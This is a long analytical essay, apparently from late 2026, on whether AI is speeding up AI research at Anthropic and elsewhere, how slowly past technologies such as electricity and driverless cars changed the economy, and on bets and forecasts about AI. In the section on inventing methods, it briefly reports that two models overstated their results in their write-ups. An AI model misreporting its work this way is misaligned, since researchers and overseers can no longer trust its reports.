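Outsiders can't check much of this. Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details might help its competitors move faster.

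That reason is plausible, since a competitor could learn a lot from the details of what had worked. But the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks, which a reader would need to decide between Cotra's model and a stricter one. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not end the disagreement.

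Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that point. METR also depends on companies for future access, and admitted that criticizing redactions could jeopardize it. METR's estimate is more credible than a company's own announcement, but other researchers can't yet reproduce it.

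### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In August it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, giving a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and describing a higher figure than twofold as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic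 risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

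Under the policy, a company forecast can trigger the threshold, which makes sense because the warning should come early. But the filing is not evidence that AI had already doubled the pace of progress. METR's estimate addresses that question more directly, and METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3.

Anthropic also has conflicting motives. Rapid progress could attract investors, but a company selling shares has good reason to disclose risks. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

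### Choosing experiments, inventing methods and judging results

Public tests of AI's research ability seem to contradict one another. The most favorable to AI is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which has eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or human expert designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. *TasteVal* compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and found that the model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

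If Opus 5.5 can reach the same result with 43% of the computing power, using it on such tasks is like having more than twice as many chips. This would help explain how AI could speed up research even when chips are scarce. The models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) found much less ability. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence of whether they could have invented it.

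In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two strong papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, which was the most time-consuming work. But the papers' authors, who were well placed to judge the results, rejected both. Two papers make a small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question.

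These findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. In TasteVal, the model is given a problem and a definition of success, and it chooses what to try next. Epoch's models had to come up with their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had to judge whether their results answered the question, and a researcher who can't do this may build on a mistake for weeks. In METR's November tests, models showed a similar weakness when they had to design useful evaluations of AI.

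Choosing a project is also different from choosing experiments within one. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE (not related to TasteVal) from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of the difference between TasteVal and the other tests may also come from timing, since Opus 5.5 is newer than Sol and Fable 5. Researchers could test this by giving one model all of these kinds of task, including inventing a method that people developed after its training data ended. Until then, it is reasonable to treat invention and self-assessment as the parts of research that AI speeds up least. In the bottleneck formula, they belong to the share that still takes as long as before.

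### Measuring self-sustaining feedback

Progress can double in pace without becoming self-sustaining. The pace could then hold steady, or fall back once the easy improvements ran out. The feedback sustains itself only if each gain in capability raises the pace further without extra people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues express this as the product of three quantities, which must be greater than 1:

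return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The first is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. By their rough estimates, efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, so the first is about 1. The third is about 6.5, which means that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise effective research effort by more than about 15%.

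Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To see how close AI has come to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff went from little measurable benefit from AI to a reported fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to 9% per point, which is well short. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

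The 12-fold gain that Cotra mentions would come to about 17% per point if it had also taken 16 points. But the 12-fold gain is for newer internal models, which are probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers' productivity also rises faster than total research effort, because research still needs computing power. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If research effort has recently grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, with no matching rise in algorithmic progress, the return to research is lower and each point has to contribute more than 15%. They conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger and could become self-sustaining in the near future.

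Benchmark scores can't show how much AI speeds up AI research, because they combine the contributions of AI, people and chips. METR (2026) also points out that an acceleration in capabilities becomes visible only after a company has built the better models. A company could test for a speedup more directly by randomly giving comparable research teams either the newest model or its predecessor, keeping team size and computing power equal. After several months, it would measure how much each team had reduced the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance.

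If the newer model raised research effort by clearly more than the threshold for each point on the index, and its successor did the same, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining feedback. As a cheaper alternative, companies could publish their growth in algorithmic efficiency and how they divide R&D spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. Outside economists could then estimate the return to research and track whether the product of the three quantities was approaching 1.

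## Electricity, driverless cars and the delay before economic effects

Even if AI companies double the pace at which their models improve, the rest of the economy may change much more slowly. Businesses have to find uses for the models, pay for them and rearrange their work. American factories had access to electricity for about forty years before it did much for their productivity. Google's driverless cars were on public roads for eleven years before they became a service that anyone could use, and then only in part of one city. The two delays had different causes, both of which apply to AI.

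### Why electric factories took forty years

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, at first for lighting. Electricity later became the standard example of a general-purpose technology, but factories were slow to take it up, as the economic historian Paul David showed:

| Year | Share of US factories' mechanical power that was electric |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
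| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Productivity took even longer to respond. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, the ratio of output to the labor and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

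The explanation is how factories used the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity usually kept the shafts and had each motor turn one section of them, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some fuel but left the building and the flow of work much as before. A new plant could do far better, but *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David as saying that replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants" was not profitable. Electricity was also expensive until large regional utilities brought the price down after about 1914.

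In the 1920s, companies built many new plants and gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Factories no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be light, single-story buildings. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them and rearrange one department without stopping the others. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so inventions in just one or two industries cannot explain the increase.

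Electricity wasn't the only cause of the gains. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years before. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep experienced workers. David and Wright argue that the new factories and the new labor market reinforced each other.

Giving an office worker a chatbot and changing nothing else is a little like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old shafts. Microsoft's .NET team ran into this problem when its coding agent wrote changes faster than people could review them. But electricity's forty-year delay doesn't predict how long AI will take, because factory owners were waiting for buildings to wear out and for power to get cheap, while a company can try an AI model right away on the computers it already has. The part of the delay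 most likely to recur is the time needed to work out a better way to organize the work.

### Waymo from 2009 to 2026

Google began its self-driving car project in January 2009 and soon had cars on public roads, with a person ready to take over. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In 2020 it began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of Phoenix, and in 2024 it opened its San Francisco service to everyone.

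Waymo has grown fast since then. By October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities, and it had more than tripled its annual rides in 2025, to 15 million, according to the Fortune article *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In October 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a ride. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

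The best data on how the service works come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, summarizes the third quarter of 2026:

- In September, Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in the state, 50% more than a year earlier.
- Over the quarter its cars drove 33.3 million miles, but 47.9% of those miles were without a rider.
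- Remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles.
- The cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. This was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data.

This is clearly deployment, but its economic effect is still tiny. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, and Waymo accounts for roughly one in every 2,400 of those miles. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses had $372 million in revenue in the quarter and lost $2.05 billion. Even if all of that revenue were Waymo's, it would be about 0.005% of the American economy.

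Waymo's delay, unlike the factories', came mostly from getting the technology to work. A manufacturer in 1890 could buy a working motor, but nobody in 2010 could buy a car that drove itself reliably, and a car that handles 99% of situations still needs a driver for the rest. Since then Waymo has also needed vehicles, permits and money, including $16 billion from investors in February and a $5 billion loan in October. Finding riders may be getting harder too. In the third quarter its California mileage rose 18% while rides fell 3%, although Hubbard points out that a long pause in freeway service and preparations for new areas could also explain the miles driven without riders.

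Driverless cars have not yet begun to cause a reorganization comparable to the shift to single-story factories. A robotaxi today replaces a taxi and its driver. If rides became cheap enough for many families to give up their cars, cities could build on their parking lots and people might choose to live farther from work. Those changes would take decades even if the cars worked perfectly tomorrow.

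### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor base a general theory on histories like these. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) became the best-known argument that AI will change the economy gradually. They compare AI to electricity, so a "normal" technology in their sense can still be important.

The theory divides the path from laboratory to economy into stages. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, gave four, with examples:

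| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person |

Each stage has its own speed limit. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, uses lawyers as an example. After one company releases a better language model, another has to turn it into a research tool that lawyers can rely on, and law firms have to be persuaded to use it. Courts and bar associations may also need new rules, which the model's makers can't write. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate the limits as the need to build products, change how organizations work and deal with regulation.

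So a better model speeds up only the first stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should do much to change anyone's view of their theory. They also object to treating user counts as evidence of rapid adoption, because "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but nearly a year after it began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

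They add that AI often speeds up work that wasn't holding anything back. Earlier software has already made the easy parts of many jobs efficient, and where work is still slow, regulation is often the reason. Competition can also absorb the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, they may spend as much as before and settle no sooner.

Those adoption figures predate today's agents, and some of the stages now look shorter. Sumner's rewrite of Bun took 11 days and went into regular use the next month. AI companies are also their own customers, so they can reorganize their research without persuading anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside obstacles would remain even if AI learned to improve itself, but they acknowledge that self-improvement is the development most likely to prove them wrong. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has probably doubled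 therefore matters more to their theory than another benchmark record would, though it doesn't show that hospitals or builders will adopt AI quickly.

### The 3% record

Economic history is a second reason for caution. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang observe that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, a rate at which income doubles in about 23 years. Steam, electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet did not push growth above that rate.

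The 1920s show why even a great technology may not break it. Total factor productivity rose 76% over the decade in manufacturing, but only 14% on farms and about 22%, or 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole.

Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and construction no faster, the economy only about doubles, because essays can't replace the buildings people need. The same formula describes bottlenecks in AI research, but here it applies to everything people buy. It also fits recent history. Televisions and food have become cheap, so health care and education take up a growing share of spending and hold back growth more.

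Some bottlenecks are not technical. London Underground drivers earned nearly twice the national median wage, even though the technology to at least partly replace them had existed for decades. Ramani and Wang also note that job advertisements for radiologists reached a record in 2021, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists.

Their technical evidence has held up less well. They quoted a judgment that developers had "comprehensively failed to make AI walkers, AI drivers, or AI radiologists", and cited a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars, which found that all 27 that had come due were wrong. Three years later, Waymo's cars give about 51,000 rides a day in California. The predictions set dates that were too early, but they were right that self-driving cars were possible.

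The 3% record has a similar weakness, because it covers about two centuries in which every technology needed people to operate it. A forecaster in 1700 could have pointed out that no invention had produced sustained growth of even 1%. Ramani and Wang accept that growth could accelerate if AI automated innovation itself, but they want strong evidence before expecting it.

### Share of tasks times cost saving

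Economists who expect modest effects often start from a simple accounting rule:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of all work by a fifth, the whole economy becomes about 2% more productive. In an example from Narayanan's talk, based on use at the time, AI assists with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and saves about a quarter of that time, which raises productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

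The most influential calculation of this kind is in MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of US work and assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. That comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested that AI saved 27% of labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving came to 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percent a year.

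The rule is still sound, but the inputs describe the AI of 2023. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the savings from people using chatbots to write text or answer customers. Agents now finish some software tasks that take a person a week. The table shows what happens with larger inputs. The last three rows are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Case | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
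|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| All the work he thought AI could affect | 20% | 14.4% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Twice as much work, with twice the saving | 40% | 30% | 14% | 1.3% |
| Half of all work at half the cost | 50% | 50% | 33% | 2.9% |

(For large changes, costs fall by the share times the saving, and productivity rises by somewhat more. If everything costs 25% less to make, the same money buys a third more.)

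The second row now seems cautious about what AI can do. The third would require AI to help with most office work about as much as it helps with software. Epoch's tests suggest it can't yet do that without close supervision. The last row probably also requires robots, since so much work is physical. It would add nearly 3 percentage points to annual growth, which would break the historical record if other sources of growth continued.

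Even very large savings in one field add little to the whole economy. If writing software made up 2% of all costs and AI cut its price by 70%, the economy would get a one-time gain of 1.4%.

A more serious limitation is that the rule counts only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out both new products and research that speeds up later growth. Acemoglu set aside large scientific advances because he thought them unlikely to have much effect within ten years.

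### How growth could become explosive

Economists who take very rapid growth seriously begin with a different question: what happens if machines can replace workers in nearly everything?

In today's economy, machines need people. In a standard growth model where capital earns 40% of income, doubling every machine and building without adding workers raises output by only about a third. If AI and robots could do the work, doubling them would double output, including the output of more AI and robots. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes this as an economy in which output is proportional to capital and labor no longer limits it. The growth rate is then

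growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Suppose that people reinvest 30% of output and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output a year, the economy grows by 20% a year and doubles in under four years. If it produces 50 cents, the economy grows by only 5% a year, and at 33 cents growth stops. Replacing workers is therefore not enough for fast growth, because the machines must also be cheap to make compared with what they produce. But if AI also does research that makes them cheaper or better, the growth rate keeps rising.

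In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, a change like that of the Industrial Revolution. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and found such growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labor. They did not think the evidence justified high confidence.

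The two camps disagree about four things:

| Question | Modest growth | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| How much work can AI do? | A limited share of today's tasks | Nearly everything, including physical work |
| What about the rest? | It becomes the bottleneck | Little is left, or people can do without it |
| Does AI automate research? | In part, with people and experiments setting the pace | Almost fully, so progress speeds up |
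| How fast do organizations adopt it? | Over decades | Within years, under pressure from competitors |

Ramani and Wang quote the economist Matt Clancy on how much depends on the second row. He says that if some essential step in invention can't be automated, "we get no acceleration at all". His claim is about whether growth can keep speeding up, and it is compatible with an enormous change. If AI makes 95% of all work practically free and people move into the other 5%, the bottleneck formula allows output to grow twentyfold, roughly the increase in American income per person since 1820. That growth would average 3% a year if it took a century, which is no faster than the historical record, and 16% a year if it took twenty years. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly AI can spread through the work it is able to do, which is why the histories of electricity and Waymo are relevant.

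### The economy in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks twelve indicators that should move if AI is causing a transformation at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. On July 1, 2026 it saw "no decisive evidence of transformation":

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
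| Neutral | Growth in output, in labor productivity, in total factor productivity and in energy use; two measures of how far machines have replaced labor along supply chains |

None of the twelve pointed the other way. But the two "strong" results are weaker evidence about AI than the label suggests. The Lab compares each indicator with the range expected if it had stayed near its 2010 level, and it says these two have kept rising as they did before. Income was already shifting toward capital long before ChatGPT. Output and productivity, the indicators that would matter most to ordinary people, showed no break from the past.

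AI revenue, by contrast, has clearly grown fast. CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary of research by Exponential View, estimates the generative AI industry's revenue at $110 billion in 2025 and forecasts $175 billion for 2026. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, which Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes to business demand for AI. Most of this growth can be credited to AI, because AI is what the customers are buying. Still, $175 billion is only about 0.15% of the world economy. Some of it is also money that AI companies pay one another for computing, and that money may come from investors rather than customers.

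AI is widely used, but it is hard to tell how much that use matters. Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users, according to Xinhua, but a person who asks it for a recipe once a month counts as much as one who runs a business with it. CFA UK reports that large American companies now mention AI's effect on their business in investor calls three to four times as often as in 2023, and that most still haven't reported measurable results. For now, we would expect the same figures whether many of these companies were at the group-drive stage or AI was not much use to them.

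The findings on productivity and jobs are tentative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains on narrow tasks, but describes the evidence for the whole economy as "early and mixed". It also reports signs that employment effects fall disproportionately on the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI. This could be because AI does the simple tasks that companies used to give to beginners. But companies also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or after hiring too many people, and the companies affected are often in the industries that use AI most. A more convincing test would follow young and experienced workers inside the same companies, and compare early adopters of AI with similar companies that adopted it late.

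Investment is the only way AI has certainly affected the wider economy. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier, mostly on AI infrastructure. According to CFA UK, AI has also restarted growth in American electricity use. Building a data center adds to output as soon as work begins, whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive. A construction boom could therefore raise growth for several years even if AI doesn't transform the economy, and a fall in construction could hide the growth from a transformation that was happening.

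### Why growth figures are late and can miss a transformation

Growth comes last in the chain that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so electricity's effect on it was bound to be delayed. An observer in 1910 who looked only at manufacturing productivity would have seen nothing unusual, although electric power, which would later transform it, was nearly thirty years old. Reorganizing around a new technology can even lower productivity at first, because staff spend time learning and experimenting while the old equipment still costs money.

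Ordinary fluctuations in growth add to the delay. Suppose that annual growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points. An economist then needs about (2 × 1.5 / rise)² years of data to be reasonably sure that a lasting rise isn't chance. A rise of 3 points would be apparent after about a year and a rise of 1 point after nine, but a rise of 0.3 points would take a century to detect. In the second row of the productivity table, where AI affects a fifth of all work, the ten years of extra growth would end long before anyone could detect it in the total.

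Some gains never appear in official statistics. Statistical agencies often add a new product to their price indexes only after it has won a substantial part of the market, when its steepest price falls are over. In the 1990s, a US government commission concluded that the official index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, which makes measured growth too low. Free services are even harder to count. The economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching economic singularity, one of which was productivity growth that standard accounts miss. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left that test out because nobody publishes regular estimates of such growth.

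Other changes are large but barely show up in economic statistics. Nuclear weapons appeared in the national accounts as a modest item of government spending, and AI that made mass surveillance cheap might add almost nothing to output. This year's upheaval in mathematics won't affect national income because the field is too small.

David's work on factories suggests where to look for an earlier signal. The productivity surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with the switch to unit drive, so how factories used electricity was more informative than whether they used it. For AI, a regular survey could track how many companies have redesigned a whole process around it, for example by handling insurance claims without a person reading each one. It could also track whether their costs then fell below those of competitors that only gave their staff a chatbot.

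## Hype or extrapolation: bets and forecasts that can be checked

Economic evidence arrives late, so people who want to know what AI will do next have to rely on forecasts. Critics often dismiss the boldest forecasts as hype, by which they may mean that a reported result is false, that it is true but matters less than the speaker suggests, or that the speaker stands to profit from it.

Showing that a result is false requires repeating the test or finding the mistake. A critic who thinks the result's importance is inflated can accept the result and examine what the speaker concludes from it. GPT-6 Astra's test scores were real, for example, but they didn't show that "the AGI era" had begun, since OpenAI's president never said what he meant by AGI. A speaker's financial interest is often the easiest charge to prove, but it doesn't show that the result is false or its importance inflated.

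The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, even though it came out the day after Anthropic went public, when good news was especially valuable to the company. Critics can also have interests. A writer known for doubting AI may lose readers by changing his mind, but that doesn't make his doubts wrong.

Someone's stake in a claim matters more when outsiders can't check it. A company that runs ten tests and publishes only the best result can mislead people without saying anything false. Readers of METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic, for example, have to take much of it on trust.

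Forecasters can word their forecasts so that others can check them later, and a few have bet money on theirs.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, gives the terms of a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten specified tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

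At those odds, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But the odds are a weak guide to what either man believes, because both have pledged to donate their share whoever wins, so they are betting on who picks the charity.

Judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide the bet, with broad discretion. They will consider whether AI could do each task at modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. AI can therefore pass a task that no company has attempted. Some tailoring to each task is fine, but the tasks can't each need a completely separate system. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend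 on advances in hardware.

| Task (shortened) | Evidence by December 2026 | Wording open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new movie, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Little direct evidence | "know when to laugh" |
| Read new novels and answer questions about plot and motives | A model did this well for thousands of short stories, but a novel may be 20 times as long | "reliably" |
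| Write obituaries of New York Times quality | Models write fluently, but publishers' AI tools have invented quotations | "engaging", "obvious hallucinations" |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Claude finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours | "almost any", "basics" |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Little direct evidence, but software can check whether a case exists | "persuasive" |
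| Write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Claude's version of Bun went into regular use, but with 19 known faults and an expert in charge | "bug-free", "reliably" |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction | No clear case; AI novels often lose coherence | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No clear case | "Oscar-caliber" |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | AI has solved famous problems in mathematics | "paradigm-shifting", "little or no human involvement" |
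| Translate proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check | Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days | "arbitrary" proofs |

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. The books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries look hardest, so he probably needs AI to complete the other seven tasks and one of these three.

The discoveries may be his best chance, but the judges would have to interpret the wording generously, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and Claude had Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's October results fit "little or no human involvement" much better, but the judges would have to decide whether any of them shifted a paradigm.

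The wording about programs could also decide the bet. Hardly any program of 10,000 lines is free of bugs, so most professional programmers would fail the standard if it were read literally. If the judges allow as many bugs as a good programmer would leave, AI has a reasonable chance. "Reliably" is unclear too, because Marcus and Brundage didn't say whether it means nine successes in ten or 99 in a hundred. Experts also disagree about what deserves a Pulitzer. In 2012 a jury proposed three novels for the fiction prize, and the board rejected them all.

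The task about proofs is better defined. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage added a test of 20 papers from different areas, using only theorems already in formal libraries or reachable from them with limited extra reading. AI has to translate all 20. A test with a stated number of attempts and a pass mark leaves the judges much less to argue about.

On a strict reading, Marcus is still more likely to win, because AI has not clearly produced the books, screenplays or bug-free programs. But almost 13 months remain, and the evidence on mathematics looked very different a year ago.

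### An earlier bet with a dishwashing robot

In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet against people who expected AGI soon. According to the Manifold prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if at most one of their milestones occurred by the end of 2025. The milestones included a score above 90% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge, which is based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another was a robot that could reliably wash dishes, unload an ordinary dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet, without breaking anything and in less than 120% of the average human time.

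By the end of 2025, AI had passed 90% on MATH and reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad. Those two milestones were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose their bet, unless one enforces the Grand Challenge's original requirement that proofs be written in Lean. No robot had come close to meeting the dishwashing standard.

Barnett and Besiroglu's opponents needed only two successes, whereas Brundage needs eight out of ten. If AI were brilliant at mathematics but poor at most other things, Barnett and Besiroglu's opponents would win and Brundage would lose. The 2022 bet therefore tested whether AI would make any striking advances, while Marcus and Brundage's bet tests how broad its abilities are.

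The dishwashing milestone also shows that a precisely worded test can measure the wrong thing. Its speed limit is easy to check, but speed matters little when nobody is waiting for the robot to finish, so a slow robot could fail the test and still sell well.

### How to extend a trend

Bets like these fix a date and ask what AI will be able to do by then. Extrapolation fixes a level of ability and asks when AI will reach it. For a quantity that keeps doubling, such as METR's time horizon, the calculation is short:

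months until the target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

METR's latest results, as Faisal reports them, put the horizon at about 40 hours and the doubling time at 3.6 months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time was seven months. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the two rates give these dates:

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
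|---|---|---|---|
| A work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months (spring 2027) | 14 months (late 2027) |
| A work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (around the start of 2030) |

METR chose the work month as a target in its March 2025 paper. In a January 2026 note, METR says the paper forecast that models would reach it in 2030. Even at the slower rate, they would now reach it about two years sooner, because they are well ahead of the old trend.

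An error in the current horizon changes these dates by months rather than years. Even the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is 1.2 doublings, which take four to eight months.

AI will take longer to reach each target if we require greater reliability. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 80% horizon was 2.4 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. If that gap holds, AI will reach each target at 80% reliability 9 to 17 months later than the date in the table. Nobody can do this calculation for 99% reliability, because METR has no 99% horizon.

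### Will the inputs keep growing?

The dates assume that whatever has driven the trend will continue. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the usual mistake the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but it won't keep doubling until it leaves for college. He expects AI to run into limits too, such as shortages of energy and chips.

He is right that the doubling can't go on forever. Alphabet's spending on equipment and buildings more than doubled in a year, to $51.4 billion a quarter. After five more years at that rate, it would exceed $2 trillion a quarter, over 25% of American output. But we can't tell from this when growth will stop. GPT-2, the 2019 model at the start of METR's trend, had a horizon of between half a second and three seconds, so the horizon has already doubled about 16 to 18 times. Reaching a work month takes only two more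 doublings. A forecast of a work-month horizon next year is therefore much safer than a forecast of a century-long horizon in the 2030s.

Growth in time horizons could also speed up. METR's note mentions an argument that the doublings must eventually come faster, because AGI would have an infinite time horizon if no task were too long for it. Forecasters have little data on how much faster. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing only the assumption about this speedup can move the arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

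### Does AI capability have a y-axis?

Even if the inputs keep growing, extrapolation works only if the numbers on the chart keep the same meaning. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can tell us how much better one AI is than another. Test scores lack the equal intervals of a temperature scale, where a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a math test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at math, but it would be absurd to call that student 50% better.

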